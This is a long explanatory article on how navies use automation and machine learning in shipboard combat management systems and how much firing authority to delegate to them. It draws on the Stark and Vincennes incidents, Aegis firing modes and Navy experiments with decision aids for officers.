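# Machine learning in naval combat management systems and how much control navies would cede to it

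## What a combat management system does and who decides aboard

A combat management system is the software that combines a warship's sensor data, shows the result to the crew and directs the ship's weapons. It runs on workstations in the operations room (the combat information center in the US Navy), where officers direct the ship in combat. The best-known example is Aegis, which Lockheed Martin makes for the US Navy and several allies. *Thinking Warships*, a trade article in Asian Military Review, reports that British frigates, destroyers and aircraft carriers use a family of systems from BAE Systems.

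Navies now want to add machine learning to combat management systems, so that a computer derives a procedure from data instead of following one that an engineer wrote. A learned model can sort raw sensor returns or help merge several ships' tactical pictures, and engineers can retrain it on what ships record at sea. Each of these uses involves a judgement that a particular person in the operations room makes today.

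Automation reached warships long before machine learning did. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, traces the American effort to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic air attack in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He describes SAGE, the air-defence network that covered the continental United States from the late 1950s. Its computers took in reports from many radars, generated tracks and showed operators which defences were within range, and the operators then gave the orders. A later version could send updates directly to the weapons. In 1956 the US Navy began work on the Naval Tactical Data System, a smaller relative of SAGE for task forces at sea. It replaced plots that sailors had kept by hand and, like SAGE, did not learn from data.

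### One missile, step by step

Suppose a single anti-ship missile is flying five metres above the sea towards a US cruiser. Officers use the terms "kill chain" and "detect-to-engage sequence" for what happens next. US joint doctrine divides the kill chain into six steps. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021), by a student team at the US Naval Postgraduate School, divides it into 28 functions. Seven steps cover the essentials: detection, tracking, identification, threat evaluation, weapon assignment, firing and assessment.

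*Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) describes the roles in the eleven-person air-defence team of an Aegis cruiser that coordinates the defence of a carrier group. Its simulation of the team drew on interviews with five specialists who had five to fifteen years' experience. Other navies use different titles and divide the work a little differently.

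The radar systems controller operates the main radar. An electronic warfare officer watches receivers that pick up transmissions from aircraft and from the homing radars of missiles. Neither examines every echo, because software compares each one with a threshold and discards most of those from waves, rain and birds. The operator chooses the settings and has to notice when they are wrong. With a missile this low, the sea surface causes much of the difficulty.

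Once several returns appear to come from the same object, the software opens a track, a running record of the object's position, motion and presumed identity. It must also determine whether a radar track, a bearing from the electronic receivers and a report from another ship belong to one object or to three. Combining reports from several sensors or ships into one set of tracks is called sensor fusion, and BAE Systems sells a software component for the matching. A tactical information coordinator runs the data links that carry other ships' reports. US research on decision-making under stress, summarised by Calfee and Rowe, found that operators forgot track numbers or mixed them up.

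Identification calls for more judgement. The identification supervisor sends an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers, and radios a query or warning when an officer orders it. The ship's anti-air warfare coordinator manages the process, and the tactical action officer for the whole group makes the major classifications. Neither a missile nor a civil aircraft with a faulty transponder answers the challenge, so officers weigh many cues together. Calfee and Rowe used one study that listed 22 cues, including speed, altitude, point of origin and electronic emissions.

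Threat evaluation means judging which tracks are dangerous and ranking them. Software already calculates how close a track will pass to the ship and when it will arrive. The air-warfare officer has to decide whether the resulting ranking makes sense, which is easy with one missile but hard with a dozen tracks and a commercial airway overhead.

Weapon assignment is the choice of which weapon engages which threat, and when. The software works out which missiles or guns can reach the threat in time and may recommend a pairing. In this team, a second coordinator, responsible for the whole group, orders the use of the ships' weapons.

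The captain holds the authority to fire and can delegate it to the tactical action officer. The missile systems supervisor fires when ordered. One long-standing exception is the Phalanx close-in gun, which has its own radar and fire control. Once a crew member has put it in automatic mode, it can detect a target and fire on its own.

After the ship fires an interceptor, someone must establish whether it destroyed the incoming missile. The missile's track can disappear because the interceptor hit it or because the radar lost it among waves and debris. The tactical action officer then orders a second salvo or turns to the next threat, and the cycle starts again.

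### Rules, optimisation and learning

Three different kinds of program can do the software's share of this work, and manufacturers call all of them AI. In a rule-based program, people write the conditions in advance. For example, the crew might instruct the system to query any unidentified aircraft within 30 nautical miles and warn it at 20, two ranges that a user can set in Calfee and Rowe's simulation. The program responds the same way every time, and an officer can read the rule that produced the result.

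Optimisation starts from a goal and a set of limits. An engineer specifies, for instance, that the ship should minimise the chance of a hit, given eight missiles and two fire-control channels, and the computer searches for the best allocation. Because nobody wrote that allocation in advance, a crew may not see at once why one pairing ranks above another.

Machine learning further reduces how much of a system's behaviour people write themselves. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Naval Capability Development*, a March 2026 review by Ljulj, Štambuk and Slapničar, describes it as a statistical process that starts with data and looks for a rule to explain them or predict what comes next. The engineer chooses the examples and the type of model, and training sets the internal values. A learned model can pick up patterns that no one knows how to write down, but it can also fail on inputs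 unlike its examples. A large neural network, built from many layers of simple computing units, also has no readable rule that people can inspect afterwards.

Detection and classification suit machine learning because they are recognition problems, and ships collect enormous numbers of radar returns from waves, birds and airliners. Matching tracks across sensors is a similar problem. But recordings of real missile attacks are very scarce, so engineers have to train models on trials and simulations for the case that matters most. Weapon assignment suits optimisation because its goal is known and its physics is fairly well understood. The rules of engagement, a government's instructions on when its forces may shoot, are written down, and a program can check many of their conditions without machine learning.

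For each function in the kill chain, Burns and colleagues scored eight statistical and learning methods +1, 0 or −1 on four questions: what kind of output the function needs, what kind of training data exist, whether the user must receive an explanation, and how many input variables there are. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, the journal version by Johnson, Green and colleagues, presents the results. Clustering, which groups similar data without labelled examples, scored highest for initial detection. For identification, logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, tied for first with association, which extracts if-then rules from data. Linear regression scored highest for ranking threats. Neural networks did not score highest for any function, mainly because the team marked them down wherever it considered an explanation mandatory, which was almost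 everywhere.

The scores are the team's own judgements, and none of the four questions concerns how often a method is right. The result also depends on the team's assumptions. For identification, the team assumed at most nine input variables, although the officers in the study that Calfee and Rowe used drew on 22 cues. With 10 to 99 inputs, the same scoring scheme still puts logistic regression ahead of a neural network by three points to two. If the navy would like an explanation but does not require one, the two tie at three, and if it needs none, the network wins by four to three. The choice between a simple model and an opaque one therefore depends largely on how much explanation the navy decides the officer in charge should get.

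Most published claims for AI in this field are less specific. Johnson and Treadway (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, proposed using it to fuse data, generate options and predict the effects of each, but these were concepts not based on any fielded system. Asian Military Review describes AI in combat management systems as a way to distill information, send it to the right user and prioritize it, all of which a program can do with fixed rules.

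### Four levels of delegation

Whether software learns and what it may do alone are separate matters. The Phalanx gun can fire automatically on fixed logic, and a navy can confine an elaborate neural network to giving advice. The delegation level describes what the system may do alone, and four levels are enough for most purposes:

- Advise: the system offers information or a recommendation, and a person carries out any action.
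- Act if a human approves: the system prepares the action and waits for consent.
- Act unless a human vetoes: the system announces the action and proceeds when nobody stops it.
- Act automatically: the system proceeds without waiting, and may or may not report.

Engineers often use a finer scale of ten levels, which Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000 and which Burns and colleagues reproduce. At the lowest level the computer gives no help. At the next three it gives advice, at the fifth it acts if a human approves, and at the sixth it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At the top four it acts on its own, and these levels differ mainly in how much it tells the human. Military writers say "human in the loop" when the system waits for a person, and "human on the loop" when a person supervises and can intervene. The automatic modes of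 Aegis and of the Army's Patriot air-defence system, both in service since the 1980s, belong in the supervised group according to Work, because they can select and engage targets on their own and the crew can quickly take back control.

No ship has a single level. A destroyer might well use settings like these, which are an illustration and do not come from any navy's orders:

| Step | Routine patrol | Missile attack expected |
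|---|---|---|
| Detection and tracking | Automatic | Automatic |
| Identification | Advise | Act unless vetoed |
| Threat evaluation | Advise | Automatic |
| Weapon assignment | Advise | Act unless vetoed |
| Firing long-range missiles | Act if approved | Act unless vetoed |
| Firing the close-in gun | Act if approved | Automatic |
| Assessment and second salvo | Advise | Act unless vetoed |

Moving from the middle column to the right-hand one is in some ways the largest decision the captain makes. Under an automatic setting, people make their choices earlier, when someone writes the conditions and when someone later switches the mode on. Work makes the same distinction between types of weapon. A person selects the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target itself after a person activates it. An inquiry into a mistaken shot would therefore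 have to examine events hours before the launch, and perhaps an engineer's work as well.

The level of automation at one step also affects how much control a person has at the next. An officer who must approve each launch, but relies on an identity the software assigned automatically, approves only the last step. If that identity is wrong, the approval gives little protection unless the officer has time to question the identity.

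### The time available

A radar cannot see a low missile until the missile comes over the horizon. For an antenna or a target at height h, the distance to the radar horizon is about

d = √(2kRh),

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and k is 4/3, a standard allowance for the way the atmosphere bends radar waves downwards. With h in metres and d in kilometres this becomes d ≈ 4.12√h. A radar 20 m above the water has its horizon at 18.4 km, and a missile at 5 m adds another 9.2 km. The two together come to about 28 km.

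At sea level, Mach 0.9 is roughly 306 metres per second, so a subsonic missile covers that distance in about 90 seconds. A missile flying at Mach 2.5, or 850 metres per second, covers it in about 32 seconds. The time available to decide is shorter than these figures, because the radar must first form a track and the ship's own missile must have time to fly out.

Human decisions quickly use up the remaining time. The specialists whom Calfee and Rowe interviewed proposed maximum decision times of 30 seconds for a cautious watchstander, 20 for a balanced one and 10 for an aggressive one. The simulation draws times evenly between zero and those limits, so a balanced watchstander takes 10 seconds on average. If three of them have to classify the target, order the weapon and release it one after another, they take an average of 30 seconds in total. That is a third of the time available against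 the subsonic missile and nearly all of it against the supersonic one. These figures are expert estimates that nobody measured in battle, but only a large error would change the conclusion.

Delay also deprives the ship of a second chance to stop the attacker. If the defending missile also averages 850 metres per second and is fired the instant the supersonic attacker appears, the two meet about 14 km out, leaving time for another salvo. After a delay of 20 seconds they meet at about 5 km, where a second salvo would have about three seconds to work. After 30 seconds they meet 1 km from the ship. In Calfee and Rowe's simulation, a surface-to-air missile has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, and the ship fires two and then, if they miss, two more. If the shots are independent, one pair lets the attacker through 9 times in 100, and two pairs less than once in 100. The real probabilities are secret,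 but whatever they are, a slow decision increases the risk to the ship by reducing the time for a second salvo.

Burns and colleagues report that an earlier team at the Naval Postgraduate School compared three threats that left the defenders about 59 minutes, 9.7 minutes and 1.5 minutes to respond. The team assigned the slowest case to people alone and the fastest to full automation, which succeeded 83.5 per cent of the time in simulation. In the middle case, every simulated run failed with the first division of labour between crew and machine, but every run succeeded after the team automated more of the steps. This shows how strongly the model's results depended on the time available. The team's analysis did not cover whether the automated decisions were good, so Burns and colleagues set out to add the quality of decisions.

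This arithmetic gives navies a reason to delegate self-defence to the system, and other circumstances make delegation easier. Few things besides a missile fly at 300 metres per second just above the waves, so identification is less doubtful than for an aircraft at medium height. The system acts only in a limited space around the ship, and the crew can return to manual control when friendly aircraft are nearby. The case for delegation weakens as the contact becomes slower, higher and more ambiguous, because officers then have more time to decide and could misjudge the contact in more ways.

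Most of this pressure is absent in a planned attack. Officers can select the target hours or days ahead, ask for another reconnaissance pass, consult a lawyer or a higher headquarters, and call the strike off. Waiting rarely endangers their own ship, and a mistake can kill people who threatened nobody. US practice has broadly reflected this difference. Work recounts that the Pentagon developed and successfully tested LOCAAS, a munition designed to search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack any it recognised. He says the Pentagon's leaders declined to field it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high.

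Navies have long been willing to let a weapon finish an attack out of sight of anyone aboard, after an officer has chosen the target. In the early 1980s the US Navy fielded an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, never used in combat, that flew to an enemy ship's estimated position and began its own search if it found nothing there. Mobile targets make even this division between officer and weapon less clear, because a launcher that moves every few minutes brings time pressure back into an offensive operation.

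### What the officer still grasps

A veto is useful only if the person who holds it has situation awareness, which means a grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Calfee and Rowe cite research in which decision-makers lost the overall picture as their workload rose and focused on smaller elements. The work on decision-making under stress found that officers kept their first assessment of a contact throughout the incident, regardless of new information.

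Well-made software can help with both. Calfee and Rowe describe redesigned consoles that let an air-defence team do its job better with two or three fewer people. This required a better display but no machine learning. However, a smaller team has fewer people to notice a mistake, and a person who only watches a process tends to know less about its state than one who runs it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. An operator with this bias may follow a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence on the screen, or miss a danger because the system raised no alarm. Good software can make the bias worse, because operators see little reason to keep checking a system that has been right five hundred times.

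Suppose a system recommends firing, the officer has ten seconds to respond, and a proper check of the track's history takes twenty. If the rule requires approval, the officer can either approve without a full check or hold fire as the missile approaches. If the rule allows a veto, the system fires unless the officer objects. An officer who cannot finish the check in time is relying on the machine's judgement under either rule, even though the two levels of control look very different on paper.

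## Aegis, the Stark and the Vincennes

Work explains that the US Navy designed the automatic mode of Aegis for air or missile raids large enough to overwhelm human operators. Whether a crew should rely on such a mode depends partly on whether it is more afraid of failing to stop an attack or of shooting at something harmless. Both mistakes happened in the Persian Gulf. On 17 May 1987 the frigate USS Stark did not fire at two incoming missiles, and 37 of its sailors died. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

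### Doctrine statements and firing modes

An Aegis crew delegates by entering doctrine statements, rules that tell the system in advance how to treat tracks that meet stated conditions. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for combat-system manuals, describes in general terms how people enter doctrine by hand to adjust and select a system's automated reactions to threats. The software does not learn these rules, so an officer can work out from a statement what it will do with any track, provided the data about the track are right.

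Public descriptions of Aegis usually give four firing modes. In manual mode, people carry out the engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the software prepares the engagement and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM, named after the ship's Standard Missiles, automates more of the preparation but still requires a human action before firing. Only Auto-Special fires without human approval, engaging any track that meets the conditions unless someone vetoes it. The Navy publishes little about these modes, so outsiders cannot be sure exactly how they work on current ships.

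A physical control also sits between the software and the launchers. Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, records that the captain of the Vincennes turned a firing key just before two missiles left the ship. Descriptions of later Aegis ships mention a similar key, the fire inhibit switch, which in its safe position prevents a launch whatever mode the software is in. A crew can use it to stop a mistaken engagement without first finding the faulty rule, but someone still has to recognise the mistake in time.

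The Navy removed the section on the Vincennes's own doctrine settings from the public version of Fogarty's report. The following statement is invented:

> If an air track is not identified as friendly, is within 20 nautical miles, is faster than 500 knots, is lower than 1,000 feet and will pass within 5 nautical miles of this ship, engage it with two missiles.

One track to compare is a subsonic anti-ship missile that has just come over the horizon, five metres above the sea. The other is the Iranian airliner, at the speed and altitude the Vincennes's computers recorded when the plane was 16 nautical miles from the ship.

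| Condition | Anti-ship missile | Airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Not identified as friendly | Yes | Yes |
| Within 20 nautical miles | Yes (15) | Yes (16) |
| Faster than 500 knots | Yes (595) | No (371) |
| Lower than 1,000 feet | Yes (16) | No (11,230) |
| Will pass within 5 nautical miles | Yes | Yes |

The missile meets all five conditions. The system would fire at it in Auto-Special, and would prepare the shot and wait in semi-automatic mode. The airliner fails two conditions, so the statement does not apply to it in any mode.

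But the crew might delete the conditions on speed and altitude because an attacking aircraft may fly high and slowly. The airliner would then meet every remaining condition, and in Auto-Special the ship would fire at it, even though the radar was accurate, the software worked as designed and no operator made an error at that moment. The mistake would be in the rule, which somebody might have written days earlier.

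A cautious rule can also miss threats. Fogarty gives the normal cruising speed of an Airbus as 450 to 460 knots, so a minimum of 500 knots excludes most airliners, but it also excludes a fighter approaching at 400. The condition on identity is only as reliable as its source. If an operator has entered the wrong identity, even a sensible rule will act on it.

### The Ship Self-Defense System and Phalanx

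On US ships without Aegis, including aircraft carriers and amphibious ships, the Ship Self-Defense System does a similar job over a smaller area. It combines detections from separate radars, the electronic receivers and the transponder interrogator, and ranks the threats. A crew can use it as a decision aid that recommends when to engage and with which weapon. In automatic mode, it can fire the weapons itself, jam the attacker's radar, or launch decoys and chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses a missile's radar.

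The Phalanx gun works at much shorter range. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* describes it as firing 3,000 rounds a minute at any missile that comes within about a mile. A subsonic missile covers that mile in a little over five seconds, enough time for the gun to fire about 260 rounds. If an officer takes five seconds to approve the shot, the gun has almost no time left to fire.

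Navies and armies in many countries have accepted this reasoning for close defence. Around 2015, an *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that had human-supervised automatic modes for attacks too sudden for a person to respond to. However, someone must still switch on an automatic gun before it can protect the ship.

### The attack on the Stark

The Stark, which did not have Aegis, was patrolling international waters during the Iran-Iraq War when an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit it with two Exocet anti-ship missiles. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation. The U.S. Navy (2018) gave a researcher a copy of his report with many passages removed.

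The crew had known about the aircraft for almost an hour. At about 8.15 pm the captain, Glenn Brindel, learned that it was flying south over the water and told the tactical action officer to watch it closely. At about 8.50 the operator of the Phalanx gun left to use the toilet, and he had not returned when the missiles struck. The captain went to his cabin at about 8.57.

The Stark's own radar picked up the fighter at 9.01. A minute later an operator predicted that it would pass four nautical miles from the ship. At 9.03, with the aircraft 43 nautical miles off, he asked permission to send a standard warning, and the tactical action officer told him to wait. The fighter turned towards the ship at 9.05, from 32.5 nautical miles, but nobody in the operations room noticed.

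The pilot launched his first missile at about 9.07. The tactical action officer saw the turn at around the same time, ordered radio warnings and told an ensign to call the captain in his cabin. The captain did not answer. The ensign also had to take over the weapons control console, but the ship's second-in-command, who had come in to discuss an administrative matter, was sitting at it. Another sailor went on deck to arm the chaff launchers, which took about 45 seconds. When a lookout called out an inbound missile, the warning reached a telephone talker in the operations room but not the officer in charge there. The first missile hit at about 9.09, and the second hit 20 to 30 seconds later.

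Accounts of the Phalanx gun's mode differ. The captain told reporters that he normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. According to a chronology in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew put it in standby at about 9.08. The U.S. Navy investigation found that it stayed in standby throughout the attack and that nobody switched it even to manual. This may explain why the gun did not sound the alarm that unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* expected from it in manual mode.

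Automatic mode alone might not have saved the ship. The missiles came from about 30 degrees off the port bow, and the Stark never turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire. A wrongly connected wire had made the gun fail a self-test intermittently. The crew had not fired it since 22 March, and some mistakenly believed they could fire it only in approved gunnery areas.

Sharp nevertheless concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship from even the first hit if the crew had used it properly. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes this conclusion and reports that the Navy let the captain and the tactical action officer, Basil Moncrief, resign without courts-martial.

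The Stark is mixed evidence that navies should delegate more. The captain's worry about harmless aircraft was reasonable in busy airspace. Even under human control, the crew had time to warn the fighter, man the consoles and turn the ship several minutes before the launch. Automatic mode can make up for slow reactions in the last seconds, but someone must first decide that the danger justifies it, and nobody aboard the Stark did.

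The attack also led to revised rules of engagement for the ships that followed. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in an endorsement attached to Fogarty's report that these rules had clarified commanders' authority to protect their ships without waiting to be fired on.

### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners and military aircraft shared. The cruiser's radar detected it at once, 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast.

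The crew began radio warnings two minutes later. After about three minutes the identification supervisor reported a possible F-14, a fighter that Iran had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. At 28 nautical miles the crew told the regional task force commander that they intended to shoot at 20 unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but ordered a warning first. One officer stood up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement.

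Rogers let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point without firing. By then one of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the operations room. As the range dropped below 15 nautical miles, Rogers heard reports that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. About seven minutes after the first detection, he decided to fire, and the missiles hit the airliner 8 nautical miles from the ship.

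An unanswered warning counted heavily against the aircraft, although Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. Recent experience gave the crew reason to suspect a threat, because in the preceding month US ships in the area had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

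### What the computers recorded

Naval engineers in Virginia extracted the radar and command data that the Vincennes had recorded on magnetic tape. Fogarty could therefore compare the aircraft's actual flight with what the crew reported at the time, wrote in a message afterwards and remembered in testimony.

| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported or remembered by crew members |
|---|---|---|
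| Altitude | A steady climb, reaching 12,950 feet at launch | A descent in the last minutes, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed near the end | 380 to 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder | A Mode III reply, which civil aircraft use, with code 6760 | A Mode II reply, which military aircraft use, with code 1100 |
| Flight path | Inside the airway, about 3.4 nautical miles from its centre line | Away from the usual airline path and moving into an attack position |

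The misidentification probably began with a separate transponder display. The identification supervisor selected the airliner's track near the airfield and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The display accepted replies only from a limited band of distances, called a range gate, which stayed over Bandar Abbas as the airliner moved away. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode II reply that the supervisor attributed to the airliner. The ship's main computer never attached a Mode II reply to the airliner's track.

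Crowe found the altitude error the most puzzling mistake. The figures that reached the captain were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. The tactical information coordinator then reported a falling altitude, and three other crew members supported him, though possibly not independently. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes, or mixed up range and altitude on his screen.

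A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy offered another explanation, which they called scenario fulfilment. Once the coordinator believed that he was watching an F-14 attack, he may have unconsciously distorted new information to fit that belief. Crew members also misremembered details. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet at a range of 6 nautical miles, but the tapes show it was at that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

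The mistaken account went up the chain of command. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor.

The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, saw the same aircraft, and several people in the ship's operations room read the altitude as rising. Two remembered identifying the aircraft as a flight carrying pilgrims, although their tactical action officer did not remember hearing this. The captain of the Sides judged the aircraft no threat, partly because its course would take it past his ship. Rogers did not have that reassurance, because the aircraft was closing on the Vincennes.

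The senior officers who reviewed the evidence disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that one piece of information would have settled the matter. He thought Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified, closing aircraft the same way even if nobody had called it an F-14. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on information from his own command system.

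### The reused track number

A widely repeated later account attributes the error to a reused track number. In this account, Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474, replaced it with 4131 and then gave 4474 to a distant aircraft that was descending. When someone on the Vincennes asked about 4474, they received that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

Parts of this account match the timeline in Fogarty. In the first minute, the Vincennes reported the airliner over its data link as track 4474, and several operators selected it under that number. The tactical information coordinator remembered the number changing to 4131 beyond 30 nautical miles. About five minutes after the first detection, an operator selected 4474 for five seconds. By then the number belonged to an object 110 nautical miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The system dropped that track 40 seconds later.

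So the number referred to two different objects within a few minutes. The second object's speed is very close to the 445 knots that the ship later reported for the airliner. But its altitude of 11,900 feet does not match the reported 7,800, and the published timeline does not establish that the distant aircraft was descending.

Fogarty did not attribute any part of the error to the reused number. He ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. This does not rule out the later account, which concerns 4474. However, the investigators could reconstruct the button presses at most consoles, and the published timeline does not show the tactical information coordinator, the main source of the false reports of a descent, selecting the distant aircraft. The Navy removed many entries from that timeline. The investigators also could not extract data from the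 display system that the captain and his two closest advisers used, so the tapes cannot show whether any of the three looked up the old number. The reuse may well have contributed to the confusion, particularly about speed, but the public evidence does not prove it.

### Did an autonomous weapon fail?

The Vincennes launched its missiles after humans approved, although people sometimes cite the incident as a case of an autonomous weapon killing civilians. Rogers asked a superior to agree to firing, held his fire at 20 nautical miles and later turned the firing key. The missile system supervisor asked for and got spoken confirmation of the order before pressing the button to authorise the launch. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order. The other was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting on, and the airliner never came near its range.

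The data were also largely right. Crowe noted that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, which left that judgement to the crew. When parts of the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the sailors who misread the data.

But the sailors read the data through equipment that made some mistakes likely. The four large screens in front of the captain showed tracks on a flat map and could not display altitude in real time. To check whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to read its altitude on a smaller screen, remember the number and compare it with the next one, during a gun battle. The airway appeared on a large screen as a single line, although it was 20 nautical miles wide, and Rogers treated an aircraft three or four miles from the centre as suspicious. The transponder's range gate did not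 follow the selected track. So many crew members used the internal voice circuits that it was difficult to get information across.

Officials who found the crew free of negligence still saw faults in the equipment. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the range gate follow a selected track. Crowe wanted an indication of whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and further work to fit the displays to their users. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays when he released the findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A 1992 thesis on The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988*, a page of declassified documents, looks for an explanation in organisation and context rather than in stress alone. The shootdown also prompted the US research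 on decision-making under stress.

A better display would have made the altitude quicker to check, but someone would still have had to check it. Crist pointed out that the force anti-air warfare coordinator, Rogers's main adviser on the air threat, had a console in front of him that would have shown the altitude increasing. He accepted the shouted reports without checking the console. Rogers had also modified the usual organisation for the Gulf, which left an inexperienced officer in the post that should have provided a second check.

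The ship's speed and reach posed a deeper design problem. Fogarty observed that US naval weapons could reach a contact at longer range, and often more quickly, than sensors could evaluate it, especially in the narrow Gulf. The Navy had designed its means of telling friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for the open ocean. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a broader version of this argument. It treats brittleness and opacity as design problems and contends that fielding a system largely locks in the conditions for human oversight.

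Work draws a different lesson. He attributes the shootdown to the commanders' cognitive overload and argues that better automation for combining and processing data might have prevented it. This is plausible for a tool that clearly displayed a climb or flagged the mismatch between the two transponder readings, but less plausible for automatic firing. A rule to engage any unidentified aircraft that kept closing and ignored warnings would also have selected Flight 655, probably at 20 nautical miles, where Rogers held fire. The airliner would have been safe only if the rule had also included a condition such as altitude.

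A superior's approval also added little protection, because the task force commander who agreed to the engagement had no usable real-time data link and could not check the ship's report. Rogers relied on an adviser, who in turn relied on a junior operator.

### Public evidence on Aegis today

Aegis remains in service, and in April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation counted it among weapon systems with autonomous functions. Little is public about how well its automation works.

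*Aegis Modernization Program*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) on the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, describes successive hardware and software updates and does not mention machine learning. The office had too little data to judge whether either current generation of Aegis, Baseline 9 or Baseline 10, was effective in operation. Tests of Baseline 9 continued to reveal problems with hardware reliability and software stability in the SPY-1 radar and the Aegis Display System. If a display failed during an attack, the crew would be less able to supervise anything the system did automatically.

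Some of the tests were also limited. In December 2023 a destroyer running a version of Baseline 9 tracked a surface ship and simulated the missile engagements. In March 2024 the first destroyer with Baseline 10 took part in a test against a medium-range ballistic missile target, again with a simulated interceptor. Problems with the radar and the weapon system kept the testers from collecting much of the data they wanted.

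DOT&E expected the Navy to finish operational testing of Baseline 9 in fiscal 2025 and of Baseline 10 in fiscal 2028. The Navy also planned to complete a simulation of the whole combat system by 2028, in which testers could try attacks too numerous or dangerous to stage at sea. The office's public account contains no results for the automatic firing modes, such as how often a doctrine statement selected the wrong track or how quickly a crew stopped it. DOT&E planned to classify its full reports on both baselines, so the public may learn little about when a captain can safely use those modes, even after the tests are complete.

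## Experiments with officers on decision aids and adjustable delegation

The Vincennes shootdown led the US Navy to start the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. Its researchers built an experimental decision aid for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, who work as a pair in air defence. In the 2000s, researchers at the Dutch organisation TNO tested software that takes over part of an officer's work when the load becomes too high. Both groups worked in simulators ashore. Neither design depended on machine learning, but both groups had to decide what should happen when the software's assessment of a track differs from the officer's, a problem that learned models also raise.

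### The TADMUS display

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the aid and its first test. The designers first analysed how the captain and tactical action officer make decisions. In 87 per cent of the exchanges in which the two worked out what was happening, they compared events with ones they had met before, and in 12 per cent they built a new explanation. For 94 per cent of their responses, they picked a known tactic that fitted the rules of engagement.

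In simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast, experienced teams using the Navy's existing displays mixed up track numbers. They also sometimes remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, or an action against one track as an action against another. Because these were failures of memory, the designers put more of each track's history on the screen. They decided against heavy filtering of the data and left as many decisions as possible to the officers.

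One panel, the track profile, plotted the selected aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed its path each time an officer selected it. The plot also showed the range of the ship's weapons and of the aircraft's. A chart below it listed the actions the ship's standing orders called for, such as a warning, with the best time for each, and marked those already taken. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of the track, and the assumptions behind that assessment. For example, to call an aircraft a threat, an officer might have to assume that it carried a weapon, and could send a friendly aircraft to look. After the test, the designers built a revised version that also had an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Admiral Crowe had asked for this kind of indicator in 1988.

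Eight expert teams tried the aid in a simulated operations room. Each team played two scenarios with its usual displays alone and two with the aid as well, for 32 runs in all. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. Every scenario presented a very large number of tracks in a short time, many of them ambiguous.

The researchers asked each pair of officers at set moments which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the aid, the teams picked out significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario. The difference disappeared late in the scenario, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious by then. Teams with the aid were also more likely to take defensive action in time against an imminent threat. They did not warn more aircraft or point fire-control radars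 at more of them, either of which can provoke an attack.

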